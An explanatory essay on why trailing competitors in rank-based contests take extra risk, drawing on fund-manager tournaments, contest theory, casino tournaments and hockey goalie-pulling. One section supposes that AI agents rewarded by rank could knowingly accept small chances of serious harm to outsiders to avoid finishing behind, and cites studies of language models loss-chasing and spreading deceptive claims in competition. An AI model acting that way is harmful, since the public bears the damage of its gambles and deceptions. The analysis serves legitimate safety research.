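# Risk-taking by competitors who are behind: fund managers, athletes and AI agents

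## Contests, rank and the choice of risk

In economics, a tournament is a contest in which rewards depend on finishing order, not on the size of the result. Promotions often work this way, as do sports leagues, many bonus schemes and some methods of training AI systems. Tournaments give people a reason to work harder, but they can also encourage people to take risks, especially those who are behind.

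Two managers run rival mutual funds, which pool many investors' savings to buy shares. In July, Manager W's fund is up 12% since January and Manager L's is up 8%. Whoever has the higher return at the end of December gets a bonus, and the other gets only a salary. The finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks use this case in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*. The percentages are added here for illustration.

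The July order is an interim ranking, meaning the order of competitors partway through a contest, while they can still change how they play. W is the leader and L is the trailing competitor. Suppose either could move into safe bonds and earn another 3% by December. If both do, L finishes four points behind and gets no bonus. But L could instead buy a few speculative shares, with one chance in four of gaining 11% and three chances in four of losing 5%. L's investors would be giving up a certain gain of 3% for an expected loss of 1%, but L would be better off. If W stays in bonds, the shares raise L's chance of the bonus from zero to one in four, and if they fail she still comes second, as she would have with bonds.

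L wants the shares for their variance, a measure of how widely the possible results of a choice spread around their average. (Its square root is the standard deviation, which people in finance call volatility when they measure it on returns.) She gives up expected return to get that variance, mostly on other people's savings. W has the opposite interest and may cut his risk to protect his lead, which Brown and Starks call "locking in".

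The gamble suits L only because her employer uses a rank reward, a bonus for beating other managers. Suppose the employer switched to an absolute reward, so that each manager's pay rose and fell in step with the fund's return, whatever others achieved. The speculative shares would then cost L money on average, just as they cost her investors, and she would buy the bonds unless she enjoyed risk for its own sake.

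The contest between W and L is also winner-take-all, meaning it has one prize and second place pays the same as last. Larger contests often have several prizes. Brown and Starks describe a typical bonus scale that pays 100% of salary for a finish in the top quarter of comparable funds, 50% for the next quarter and nothing below the middle. A manager just under the middle gets the same bonus as the manager in last place, so anyone heading for the lower half has little to lose by taking more risk. However, Brown and Starks add that terrible losses might get L fired.

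Actual pay mixes both sorts of reward. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, point out that fund managers typically earn a fee in proportion to the assets they manage, and that new money flows towards the funds with the best relative performance. They leave the proportional fee and the threat of dismissal out of their model to study the contest by itself. Predictions about a pure tournament may therefore fail for a real manager whose pay is only partly a prize.

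### Risk and effort

Competitors can choose how much effort to make and how much risk to take. *Gambling in Contests*, a 2022 paper on competitors who choose both, gives the example of a researcher deciding between a conventional project with predictable returns and a risky one with the same expected return but a much larger variance. The researcher might put the same hours into either project.

Economists first studied how contests affect effort. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a firm would pay by rank. One of their examples is a vice-president whose salary triples on the day of promotion to president. The person's skills are unlikely to have tripled that day, so the salary makes more sense as a prize meant to make people work well in the years before anyone wins it.

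Their model has two workers. Each produces an output q = μ + ε, where μ is the worker's average output and ε is luck, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. A worker can raise μ by investing in skill, at a cost C(μ). The larger output wins, and the margin of victory makes no difference to anyone's pay. If the winner's prize exceeds the loser's by an amount D, then in equilibrium each worker invests up to the point where

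C′(μ) = D × g(0).

The left side is the cost of one more unit of average output. On the right, g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. It roughly measures how likely the contest is to be close, which matters because extra effort changes the winner only in a close contest. When each worker's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) equals 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves the return on extra effort. A firm can offset this by widening the gap between the prizes, D. Raising both prizes by the same amount does not change effort, because only D appears in the condition. Lazear and Rosen show that, for workers who care only about their average pay, a well-chosen pair of prizes produces the same investment as paying each worker for output.

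Lazear and Rosen state in a footnote that the worker "has no choice over" σ, so contestants in this model cannot choose how much risk to take. They add that risk-averse workers tend to favour overly cautious strategies, which suggests that excessive risk was not Lazear and Rosen's main concern. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, added this choice to the same kind of tournament, letting contestants influence both the spread and the average of their output. In equilibrium, they take excessive risk and make little effort. The condition above suggests why the two go together. When σ is large, luck decides most contests, so working harder does little to improve a contestant's chance of winning.

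Unlike W and L, the workers in Lazear and Rosen's model commit themselves before the contest starts and never find out partway through who is ahead. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton credit Bronars (1987) with first noting that when two competitors can react partway through, the follower has an incentive to increase risk and the leader to reduce it. How much the follower stands to gain from more risk depends on the size of the gap compared with the spread of results still possible.

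In *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, Knoeber and Thurman (1994) study effort and risk-taking outside finance, in American-style contract farming, where growers raise broiler chickens for rewards that depend explicitly on relative performance. One prediction they set out to test is that changing the level of the prizes should not affect performance if the differences between prizes stay the same. Another is that in a contest between unequal growers, the more able should choose the less risky strategies.

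### Loss-chasing and fixed pass marks

A trailing competitor who takes risks looks much like a gambler trying to win back lost money. Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, describe loss-chasing as the tendency to continue or intensify gambling to recoup previous losses. They look for it by examining when players stop, how much they stake and how fast they play. Loss-chasers want to get back to their own starting point, whether or not they have a rival.

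L's fund is up 8%, so she has no loss to recover, and she has a reason to gamble only because W's is up 12%. The motives to recover a loss and to protect or improve a rank can even favor opposite choices. A fund that is down 10% in a year when its rivals are down 15% has a reason to take more risk to recover its loss and a reason to take less to protect its lead. Real competitors often lose money and fall behind at the same time, and then a rise in risk fits either explanation. A study can separate the two motives cleanly by holding a competitor's own result fixed and changing the rival's.

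The other scheme that closely resembles rank reward is a fixed pass mark. Suppose L's employer promised the bonus for any return above 12%, regardless of W's return. L, at 8% in July, would again have a reason to take risk, because safe bonds paying 3% would leave her just short. Lazear and Rosen found that trying to beat a fixed standard can have the same effect on effort as trying to beat another player.

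The main reason is that a pass mark stays where it is. W can see L's gamble coming and respond, and L has to allow for his response. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton draw the same line between active competitors, who might react strategically, and a passive benchmark such as a share index, which does not react at all. (An index does move with the market, of course. It just does not move because of anything L does.)

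A rival's result also depends on luck, so in Lazear and Rosen's model the variance that matters is 2σ² against a rival but only σ² against a fixed standard. Luck that affects both rivals equally does not change the gap between them. A market crash that hit both funds equally would leave W four points ahead, but it could put a fixed target out of reach for both. Everyone can pass an exam, but in a tournament somebody is nearly always behind and still has a reason to gamble even if the whole field improves.

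Researchers have begun to look for forms of this behaviour in AI that do not involve a rival. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 each and a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so that the average bet lost a tenth of its value. They tracked how the models changed their bets after a loss, and in some conditions asked each model to set its own target balance. This set-up can show loss-chasing and the effect of a self-chosen target, but not the effect of rank, because there is no other player. Reckless betting at the machine may well be a concern, but it is not evidence of what a model would do if a rival were ahead.

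### From rank reward to reckless AI

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task through many steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a program that runs code. An agent rewarded for beating other agents might face L's choice with something other than a few per cent of a fund at stake. The worry is that it would knowingly accept a small chance of serious harm to avoid finishing behind. Rewarding rank alone does little to discourage this. Unless someone adds a penalty for damage, an agent that narrowly comes last gets the same reward as one that comes last after doing enormous damage.

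Researchers have already studied races between AI developers, which are companies or states rather than AI agents. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ask whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond to the level of danger, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Their experiment used human participants. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models into the same kind of idealised race, which makes it more directly relevant to AI agents.

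The argument from rank reward to reckless AI needs five premises, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

1. **Being behind makes risk pay.** Under rank reward, a trailing competitor can raise its chance of winning by taking a gamble that lowers its expected result. The example of L shows that this is possible. It does not show how often it is true, and the answer may change with the number of rivals, the time left, the leader's response and the threat of removal for a very poor finish.

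2. **Real competitors respond.** People may fail to notice the incentive, or may notice it and care more about keeping their jobs. Mutual funds became the standard test after Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared the risk that midyear winners and losers took in the rest of the year. Sport and laboratory contests offer other tests, with clearer rules and rankings that everyone can see.

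3. **Some AI agents get their reward this way.** In the training method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, propose, an agent's attempts at the same task meet in a knockout tournament, and *ArenaFlow* (2026) likewise computes an initial reward from an attempt's finishing place. This is rank reward in a literal sense. L's problem has a further ingredient, though, which is that she knows in July that she is behind. An agent that never learns its interim ranking cannot react to it.

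4. **AI agents respond too.** A reward that favours gambling from behind may or may not produce an agent that gambles from behind. Training could fail to teach the habit, or could teach a general taste for risk that has nothing to do with rank. An agent might also pick up the behaviour from human examples without anyone having rewarded it for rank. Only watching agents that know they are trailing, and comparing them with agents that know they are ahead, can settle this.

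5. **The added risk can fall on outsiders.** In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, unsafe choices raise a player's own chance of a setback, so the person who takes the risk also bears it. Many real gambles are different. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for customers, voters and online audiences, notes that the public typically bears the cost of deceptive product claims and disinformation, while the organisations that deploy the models answer for it only if a court finds them liable. For a catastrophe the harm would also have to be very large, which calls for a tail loss: a very large loss that happens with small probability. An agent can gamble recklessly for rank all day without causing one, if the worst it can do is lose the game.

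## Why a competitor who is behind can gain from risk

The argument starts from the premise that a competitor who is behind can gain from taking risk. In a simpler version of the example with two fund managers, L is d percentage points behind W. W has moved into bonds, so his final return is fixed, and every portfolio open to L has the same expected return as those bonds. L will therefore finish d points behind on average whatever she buys, and she can choose only σ, the standard deviation of her return over the rest of the year.

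Suppose her returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Her final margin over W is then −d + σZ, where Z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She wins if σZ is larger than d, which happens with probability

1 − Φ(d/σ).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(x) is the chance that Z falls below x.

If L is two points behind, a portfolio with σ = 1 gives her a 2.3% chance of the bonus. With σ = 2 her chance is 15.9%, and with σ = 4 it is 30.9%. Her average result is the same in all three cases, but the two points she has to make up are two standard deviations when σ is 1 and only half of one when σ is 4.

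The wider spread also makes very bad results more likely. With σ = 4, L has about one chance in six of finishing at least six points behind. In a winner-take-all contest this doesn't hurt her, because she would probably have lost anyway and the margin doesn't matter. As σ grows, the two-point gap has less effect and her chance of winning approaches 50%, but never exceeds it.

Extra risk can help L even when it lowers her expected result. Suppose the σ = 4 portfolio loses her one point on average, perhaps because of trading costs. She then expects to finish three points behind, and she wins with probability 1 − Φ(3/4), or 22.7%. With the σ = 2 portfolio, which has no such loss, she would win with probability 15.9%.

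The further behind she is, the worse a gamble she can take and still improve her chance of winning. If she is d points behind, moving from a standard deviation of σ to a larger one, σ′, improves that chance as long as it lowers her average result by less than d(σ′/σ − 1) points. When she is two points behind and her alternative is σ = 1, she should take the σ = 4 portfolio if that lowers her average by less than six points. When she is only a tenth of a point behind, the limit is 0.3 points.

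The competitor in last place does not necessarily gain the most from gambling. If nothing else changes, doubling σ from 2 to 4 adds about 15 percentage points to L's chance when she is two points behind. It adds only one percentage point when she is a tenth of a point behind, since she already has a nearly even chance, and 0.6 when she is ten points behind, since she will almost certainly lose either way. A given gap also becomes larger relative to σ as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for scores to vary. Anyone hopelessly behind may therefore find that a small reason for caution outweighs the gain, or may just give up. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest in which players can quit. A follower who is not far behind stays in, hoping that a risky move will close the gap. As the variance of the risky move shrinks to zero, the model becomes a race in which even a tiny lead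 is enough to drive the other player out.

### Locking in

W stood still in that calculation because the example made him. Would he choose to? Let σ_L and σ_W be the standard deviations of the two managers' returns, and suppose the returns are independent. The standard deviation of the gap between them is √(σ_L² + σ_W²), and L wins with probability

1 − Φ(d/√(σ_L² + σ_W²)).

Risk taken by either of them helps L, so she wants as much as possible and W wants none. If L is two points behind and takes σ = 4, W wins 69.1% of the time by staying in bonds, but only 63.8% of the time if he also takes σ = 4.

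Chen and colleagues prove a more general version. In their two-player contest, the leader always locks in and the follower always takes the maximum risk, even if the lead is only a hundredth of a point. The proof holds for results with any symmetric, continuous distribution that has a single peak, not just a bell curve.

Races without a fixed end have similar results. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless research race picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, players continuously collect a payoff that depends on how far ahead they are. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

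With a third player, the leader has to beat the better of two rivals, and the better of two results is usually above average. Suppose both rivals are at zero and each takes σ = 1. Each will finish at zero on average, but the better of the two will average 0.56. A leader who is only 0.1 ahead is therefore behind the result she will probably need to beat.

If she has a lead of a and takes no risk, she wins only if both rivals fall short of a, which happens with probability Φ(a)². The table compares this with her chance of winning if she also takes σ = 1.

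| Lead over both rivals | Wins by standing still | Wins by gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.1% | 36.2% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 96.9% |

She should gamble if her lead is 0.1 and lock in if it is 1. The better choice changes at a lead of about 0.53. Locking in has the greatest advantage at a lead of around 1.5. Beyond that the advantage shrinks, because a leader who is far enough ahead will probably win either way.

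Chen and colleagues' rule compares the leader's lead with the distribution of the best result among her rivals. If her lead is below the mode (the most likely value), she should take maximum risk. If it is above the median, she should lock in her lead. Between the two, her choice depends on how much risk the contest allows. The lead she needs grows with the number of rivals. With σ = 1, the median is 0.54 against two level rivals, about 1.4 against nine, and about 2.5 against ninety-nine.

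In equilibrium, the followers always take as much risk as they can. Each is below the most likely value of the best rival result, so the possible gain from a symmetric gamble adds more to its chance of winning than the equal possible loss takes away. All competitors also take as much risk as they can at the start, when they are level, because whoever gets ahead early may be able to lock in the lead later.

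In this model, followers were already taking as much risk as they could before they fell behind, and they continue to do so. Only the leader changes, by taking less risk, and only if her lead is big enough. The textbook account instead says that falling behind makes people take more risk. Under both accounts, followers take more risk than leaders late in the contest, so comparing the two groups at that point can't show which account is right. That requires knowing who changed their risk-taking, which matters a good deal for the evidence on mutual funds.

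### How many competitors win

All of these contests have one winner. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, analyze contests in which a fixed proportion of the field wins. A contestant does better with a riskier performance if fewer than half win, and with a safer one if more than half win. This remains true when all the contestants can adjust their risk, whatever the others do.

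Suppose a contest has many contestants, everyone's results come from the same bell curve, and the top fifth win. The cut-off is then 0.84 standard deviations above the average. A contestant has a 20% chance of clearing it, but if she alone doubles her standard deviation, her chance rises to 33.7%. If the top four-fifths win instead, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations below the average, and doubling her standard deviation cuts her chance from 80% to 66.3%. Halving it would raise her chance to about 95%.

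The average contestant starts behind the cut-off, in L's position, if a contest has few prizes, and ahead of it, in W's position, if it has many. Once there is an interim ranking, a contestant's own position matters too, so someone who has fallen well below the cut-off has a reason to gamble even if there are many prizes. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) advise maximum variability for a contestant in a weak position, whether because of low ability, a handicap or poor earlier results, and minimum variability for one in a strong position. They also find cases in between where moderate risk is best.

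The rule also applies to punishments. An employer who fires whoever finishes last out of ten has set up a contest with nine winners, so most of the employees should play safe. Chen and colleagues say that if their model included such a punishment, managers who are unlikely to win but are not last would reduce their risk late in the year. A real fund manager may face both a scarce bonus, which encourages risk, and a threat of removal, which discourages it.

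Scarce prizes also create a problem for whoever runs the contest. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, argue that contestants take more risk as a contest becomes more competitive, which weakens the link between ability and winning. An employer who wants to find the best people may do better with a laxer standard or a smaller pool of candidates.

### Copying and breaking away

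L needs the gap between her and W to change, and variance in her own return does less to change it when the two managers' returns are positively correlated. Suppose L is two points behind and both managers hold shares with σ = 2. If their returns are unrelated, L wins 24% of the time. If the returns have a correlation of 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that they move in step, she wins only 1.3% of the time. She takes the same risk in both cases, but in the second, most of the movement in her return is matched by W's and leaves the gap unchanged.

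A leader can use this. If W cannot get out of shares, he can still protect his lead by buying the ones L owns.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) applies this idea to a research race in which two laboratories with fixed budgets each choose between two lines of research. One example is the choice of ceramic for a superconductor. A material either works or it doesn't, so two laboratories that test the same one succeed or fail together. If they test different ones, their successes are independent.

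Suppose the better material works 50% of the time and the other works 40% of the time, and the leading laboratory tests the better one. If the laggard tests it too, both get the same result and the gap cannot change. If the laggard tests the other material, it gains a step with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and loses a step with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. On average it falls further behind, but testing the same material as the leader would give it no chance of catching up.

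The leader wants to choose the same line of research as the laggard, who wants to choose a different one, so being predictable would hurt either of them. When the two lines are equally promising, each laboratory picks one at random. When one is slightly better, the leader picks it more than half the time and the laggard less than half the time, and the lead grows on average. Cabral proves this only for small differences in promise and, in the main version, for a leader who is far ahead. If one line is much better, both laboratories choose it.

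Cabral compares research races to sailing races. When two boats race, the leader stays close to the course of the boat behind so that a change of wind is likely to affect both. With more boats, the leader's best strategy is much more complicated, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research races with more than two competitors.

Gaba and colleagues find that contestants should try to make their results less correlated with the others' when fewer than half win, and more correlated when more than half win. A contestant who only needs to avoid finishing near the bottom is safest with results similar to everyone else's.

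### Taylor's gambling leader

*Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments* (Taylor, 2003) reverses the usual prediction. In its game, two funds each choose between a risky and a riskless investment, and the fund that is ahead gambles.

Hallahan and Faff set out the reasoning in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*. A manager who is losing to a fixed benchmark, such as a share index, gambles, while one who is beating it plays safe. When two managers compete against each other, the winner expects the loser to gamble, and so gambles too to keep the lead. The loser sees that the winner is more likely to succeed and plays safe.

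As stated, the argument seems incomplete, because if W knew that L was going to play safe, he could play safe too and be certain of winning. But a small example shows how a leader can end up gambling more often. Suppose the only risky investment is the share market as a whole and the only safe one is bonds. If L and W choose the same investment, W keeps his lead and wins. Suppose also that the market has a 40% chance of beating bonds by more than W's lead, and a 20% chance of trailing bonds by more than W's lead.

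If W always chose bonds, L would choose shares and win 40% of the time. If he always chose shares, L would choose bonds and win 20% of the time. W does best by choosing at random, with a two-thirds chance of shares and a one-third chance of bonds. L then wins 13.3% of the time whichever she picks. L does best by choosing shares only one-third of the time, so the leader takes the risk twice as often as the follower.

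W leans towards shares because the greatest threat to his lead is that L will hold shares while W holds bonds, and W can block this by holding shares too. Like Cabral's leader, W is copying the laggard, which works only if both managers have access to the same risk and no other. Chen and colleagues describe the extra risk in Taylor's result as systematic, meaning that it comes from the market as a whole. If L can buy speculative shares whose returns are unrelated to those of anything W might own, taking risk no longer protects W, and bonds are again his best choice.

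Limits on what managers may trade can also reverse the usual prediction. In *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010), when managers cannot sell short (bet on a price falling), those who are ahead partway through the period hold more volatile portfolios than those who are behind. So greater risk-taking by a leader is not by itself evidence against tournament incentives. One has to know which risks were available and whether the leader could take them too.

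### Gambles that lose on average

L accepted a losing gamble because she was behind. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) describes a contest in which people take losing gambles without knowing whether they are behind.

One example is a casino tournament. Everyone pays the same entry fee and gets the same number of chips, and whoever has the most chips at the end wins the pot. On average, players lose money on the casino's games. Each player can see her own chips but not anyone else's. She may stop whenever she likes, and must stop if she runs out.

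If everyone kept their chips, they would all have an equal chance of winning, but any one player could improve her chance by gambling until she was a single chip ahead and then stopping. With a large enough stack, she would almost certainly get there before going broke, even at slightly unfavourable odds. Every player has this incentive, so in equilibrium they all gamble. With two players and fair odds, each player's final stack is equally likely to be any size between zero and twice the starting amount. Feng and Hobson (2016) restate this result in *Gambling in contests with random initial law*.

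The size of the losses is more surprising. Suppose two players start with 100 chips each, and a player's stack has a standard deviation of one chip over a minute of play. Seel and Strack's formula for the average final stack gives these losses:

| Average loss per minute of play | Average loss per player by the end |
|---|---|
| 0.001 chips | 2.8 chips |
| 0.01 chips | 8.6 chips |
| 0.1 chips | 1.5 chips |

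Players lose less when the odds are very bad than when they are slightly bad, because they stop sooner. When the odds are only slightly bad, it is worth playing on for a long time, and the small losses add up. An employer who pays by rank and bears the losses therefore loses most on gambles that look nearly harmless at any given moment. *Gambling in Contests* recommends paying for absolute performance instead, which removes the reason to play at all when the odds are bad.

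In one version of the model, the players start with unequal stacks. The player with fewer chips keeps playing until she goes broke or reaches her rival's starting stack. If she reaches it, she then plays as her rival does. If she starts with 50 chips against 100 and the odds are fair, she goes broke half the time and wins the tournament a quarter of the time. At unfavourable odds, unequal stacks raise losses as a percentage of the chips at stake.

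The players need to be able to react to their own luck. If the odds were unfavourable and two players had to decide in advance exactly how long to play, they would both stop immediately. The losing game is attractive because a player can quit as soon as it has gone well.

### When being behind does not make risk pay

The casino player who plans to stop once she is a chip ahead wins a little nearly every time but occasionally loses everything. When results are this lopsided, higher variance does not necessarily mean a better chance of catching up.

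Suppose L is two points behind, W is in bonds, and L can take a gamble with a 97% chance of gaining 3 points and a 3% chance of losing 97. The gamble's average gain is zero, but it would win her the bonus 97% of the time, far above the 50% limit that applied to bell curves. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of gaining 99 points and a 99% chance of losing 1 also has an average gain of zero. Its standard deviation is about 10, yet it gives her only a 1% chance of the bonus, less than the 2.3% from an ordinary portfolio with σ = 1.

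L needs a good chance of gaining more than two points, and higher variance is only one way to get it. The proofs by Chen and colleagues assume symmetric gambles, so they don't cover lopsided ones. If a trailing competitor can find lopsided gambles, the most attractive may be one with a near-certain small gain and a small chance of a large loss. The premise that a competitor who is behind can gain from risk then holds, but in a more worrying form than the textbook one. The premise may fail if the only gambles available offer a small chance of a large gain and a likely small loss.

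It can also fail when added risk lowers expected return too much. When L was two points behind, she was willing to give up one point of expected return to move from σ = 2 to σ = 4. If the move took three points instead, her chance of winning would drop from 15.9% to 10.6%, and she should stay at σ = 2. In Goriaev, Palomino and Prat's *Mutual Fund Tournament*, a game between two managers who care about rank, the manager who is behind partway through has a reason to raise risk. But Chen and colleagues note that the size of the lead starts to matter in this model when changing risk is costly, even though there are only two funds.

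Whether L gains from a gamble depends as much on how she is rewarded as on how many points the gamble loses her on average. Suppose her employer paid her a fixed sum for every point by which she beat W and deducted the same sum for every point by which she fell short. This would still be relative pay, but not rank reward. A gamble that left her average score unchanged would leave her average pay unchanged, and one that lowered her average score by a point would lower her average pay, so being behind would give her no reason to gamble.

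Pay based on relative performance can make people more cautious when winning brings no sharp jump in reward. Wang and Ye (2023), in *Fund Managers' Competition for Investment Flows Based on Relative Performance*, model funds that attract money based on their performance relative to the average fund. The funds generally cut back on distinctive investments and herd together, which hurts their performance after fees. The exceptions are funds at a serious disadvantage, which may take excessive risk.

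Most real pay combines a prize for winning with a steady rate for performance, so whether a gamble is worthwhile depends on the size of the prize. Suppose L receives a bonus for winning and a steady payment for each point of return. Compared with the σ = 2 portfolio, the σ = 4 portfolio raises her chance of the bonus by 6.8 percentage points but lowers her average return by one point. If she cares only about her average pay, she should choose the σ = 4 portfolio when the bonus is more than about 15 times the payment for one point of return. Steady pay therefore discourages gambles that lose on average. Chen and colleagues remark that adding steady pay to a tournament would not affect its incentives, which is right for their model because taking risk there does not lower the average return.

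Finally, the gamble is useless if the leader can copy it. If W could have seen each of L's purchases and made the same one at the same moment, the gap between them would never have changed. Cabral conjectures that a leader who sees the laggard's choice before choosing gains a further advantage, and that a laggard who sees the leader's choice first gets some of that advantage back. Copying works best against a single rival, because if two followers gamble on unrelated things, a leader who fully matches one still has to beat the other.

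## How time left changes the choice: pulling the goalie in hockey

An ice hockey team normally has five skaters and a goalie to guard the net, but the rules don't require a goalie. A team that is a goal or two behind in the last minutes usually replaces its goalie with a sixth skater, a move known as pulling the goalie. The extra skater makes the team more likely to score, but the empty net makes it much more likely to concede. The move therefore lowers the team's expected goal difference, and records of thousands of games show by how much.

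Deseret News' *Why do hockey teams pull the goalie* (2025) describes a game in which Utah, losing 2–1 to Florida, pulled its goalie and let in two late goals, one of them from six feet away. Utah lost 4–1. In the National Hockey League (NHL), the top North American league, a team that loses within the regulation 60 minutes gets no points in the standings, whatever the score. The two extra goals therefore cost Utah almost nothing. (Goal difference over the whole season is the last tiebreaker between teams level on points.)

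A win earns two points. If the score is tied after 60 minutes, the teams play on until one wins, and the loser still gets one point. A tie after regulation is therefore worth about 1.5 points to each side. This rule still applies. According to *The five trends that defined the 2025-26 NHL season* (Pidutti, 2026), the league was on pace to award 328 points that season to teams that lost after regulation.

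### The last thirty seconds

When should a coach make the move? Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, answered with a model that divides the game into ten-second intervals. Asness founded an investment firm and Brown was its chief risk officer, and their main interest was in how people judge risk. They took their scoring rates from the 2015–16 NHL season:

| In each ten seconds | Trailing team scores | Trailing team concedes |
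|---|---|---|
| Goalie in the net | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Goalie pulled | 1.97% | 4.30% |

These figures come from the October 2018 draft. An earlier draft used 1.18% and 2.58% for the bottom row until the statistician Michael Lopez caught the error, and some summaries still give the old results. The October draft also still contains a sentence that fits only the old figures, about a team "not even doubling its own chance to score". With the corrected figures, pulling the goalie triples a team's chance of scoring and multiplies its opponent's by 6.6.

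So pulling the goalie worsens the trailing team's expected goal difference. Two average teams can expect to score equally often when both goalies are in place. If the trailing team pulls its goalie, it falls further behind by an average of 0.0233 goals every ten seconds, or about one goal every seven minutes.

Counting in league points instead means starting at the end of the game and working backwards. V(s, t) is the average number of points a team will earn if its goal difference is s, t seconds remain, and it makes the best choice from then on. When time runs out, V is 0 if the team is behind, 1.5 if it is level and 2 if it is ahead. The model allows at most one goal in each interval.

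A team that is one goal behind with ten seconds left must score in that time to tie the game, and a tie is worth 1.5 points on average. If the team keeps its goalie in, its chance of scoring is 0.65%, so it can expect 0.0065 × 1.5 = 0.010 points. If it pulls him, its chance is 1.97%, so it can expect 0.0197 × 1.5 = 0.030 points.

With twenty seconds left, three things can happen in the next ten. If nobody scores, the team will be in the position just described, which is worth 0.030 points. If it scores, it will be level with ten seconds to go, which is worth 0.9870 × 1.5 + 0.0065 × 2 = 1.4935 points. If it concedes, it will be two goals behind with time for only one, which is worth nothing. The two choices are therefore worth

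keep: 0.9870 × 0.02955 + 0.0065 × 1.4935 = 0.039

pull: 0.9373 × 0.02955 + 0.0197 × 1.4935 = 0.057.

The same steps give the values with thirty seconds left. "Keep" here means keeping the goalie for ten more seconds and then making the best choice.

| Time left, one goal behind | Keep | Pull | Gain from pulling now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 20 seconds | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
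| 30 seconds | 0.066 | 0.083 | 0.017 |

Pulling is better each time, but its advantage over waiting ten more seconds gets smaller as the time left increases. A little algebra shows why. Pulling adds 1.32 percentage points to the team's chance of scoring in the interval and 3.65 points to its chance of conceding. It is therefore worthwhile if

V(0, t−10) − V(−1, t−10) > 2.77 × [V(−1, t−10) − V(−2, t−10)].

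Pulling the goalie makes sense only if scoring a goal would help the team at least 2.77 times as much as conceding one would hurt it. With thirty seconds left, scoring helps about 25 times as much, because a team that is already behind has little left to lose. With ten minutes left, a one-goal deficit is still quite recoverable with the goalie in place, and conceding a second goal would seriously hurt the team's chances.

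### When to pull

Asness and Brown worked the calculation backward through the whole game. A team one goal behind should pull its goalie with 6:10 left, but not with 6:20 left. A team two goals behind should pull its goalie with 13:00 left and, if it then scores, put the goalie back until 6:10 is left. A team three goals behind should pull its goalie with 23:40 left, before the third and final period begins. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* gives 5:40, 11:40 and 17:40 instead, because it summarises the uncorrected draft.

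Their rates also show how pulling the goalie early affects the rest of a game. This example compares three times when a team that is one goal behind with 6:10 left might pull its goalie. In each case, he stays off until somebody scores.

| Goalie comes off with | Team scores next | Team concedes next | No more goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 left | 23.4% | 31.4% | 45.2% |
| 2:30 left | 27.1% | 44.5% | 28.4% |
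| 6:10 left | 28.6% | 62.3% | 9.1% |

A team that pulls its goalie with 6:10 left instead of 1:00 raises its chance of scoring the next goal by about five percentage points and doubles its chance of conceding it. Most of the benefit comes from pulling the first minute and a half earlier, so a coach who pulls at 2:30, nearly four minutes after the model's optimal time, gives up only a small part of it.

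The best time to pull the goalie depends on how often teams score. If all the scoring rates doubled, the best time for a team one goal behind would be about three minutes before the end, and if they halved, more than twelve. When goals are rare, a team has to pull its goalie earlier to have much hope of scoring. This explains some of the disagreement between studies. In 1987 Erkut used data from a period with more goals and found that the best time was with 2:50 or less left. With the lowest of Erkut's scoring rates, Asness and Brown's model gives 3:10.

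These rates are a weak basis for planning six minutes of play. Asness and Brown estimated them from 2,206 minutes without a goalie, and since coaches then rarely pulled the goalie before the last two minutes, most of that time must have come from short bursts at the end of games. A coach can send out his best forwards for a burst, but they would tire long before six minutes were up. When Asness and Brown assumed that the sixth skater produced 25% fewer goals, the best time to pull the goalie was still about four minutes before the end. The goals had to fall by 60% before the best time became one minute.

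Beaudoin and Swartz (2010), in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed simulation that includes home advantage and penalties, which send a player off for two minutes. They compared several rules for a road team one goal behind with three minutes left, simulating 150 million games for each rule. Pulling the goalie at once, and leaving him off until the score was tied, earned an average of 0.253 points, compared with 0.205 for the usual practice of the time. Three minutes is just the starting point of this scenario. Beaudoin and Swartz say they were not looking for an optimum, although Asness and Brown list three minutes as their optimal time.

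They also found a benefit that Asness and Brown leave out. In 2007–08, while one team had its goalie off, referees called 84 penalties on the leading team and 44 on the trailing team.

Asness and Brown estimate that a team gains about four points over an 82-game season by pulling the goalie at the best time rather than never pulling him. Beaudoin and Swartz estimate a gain of 1 to 1.5 points, but they compare earlier pulls with what coaches were already doing. Even a point or two can decide whether a team reaches the playoffs.

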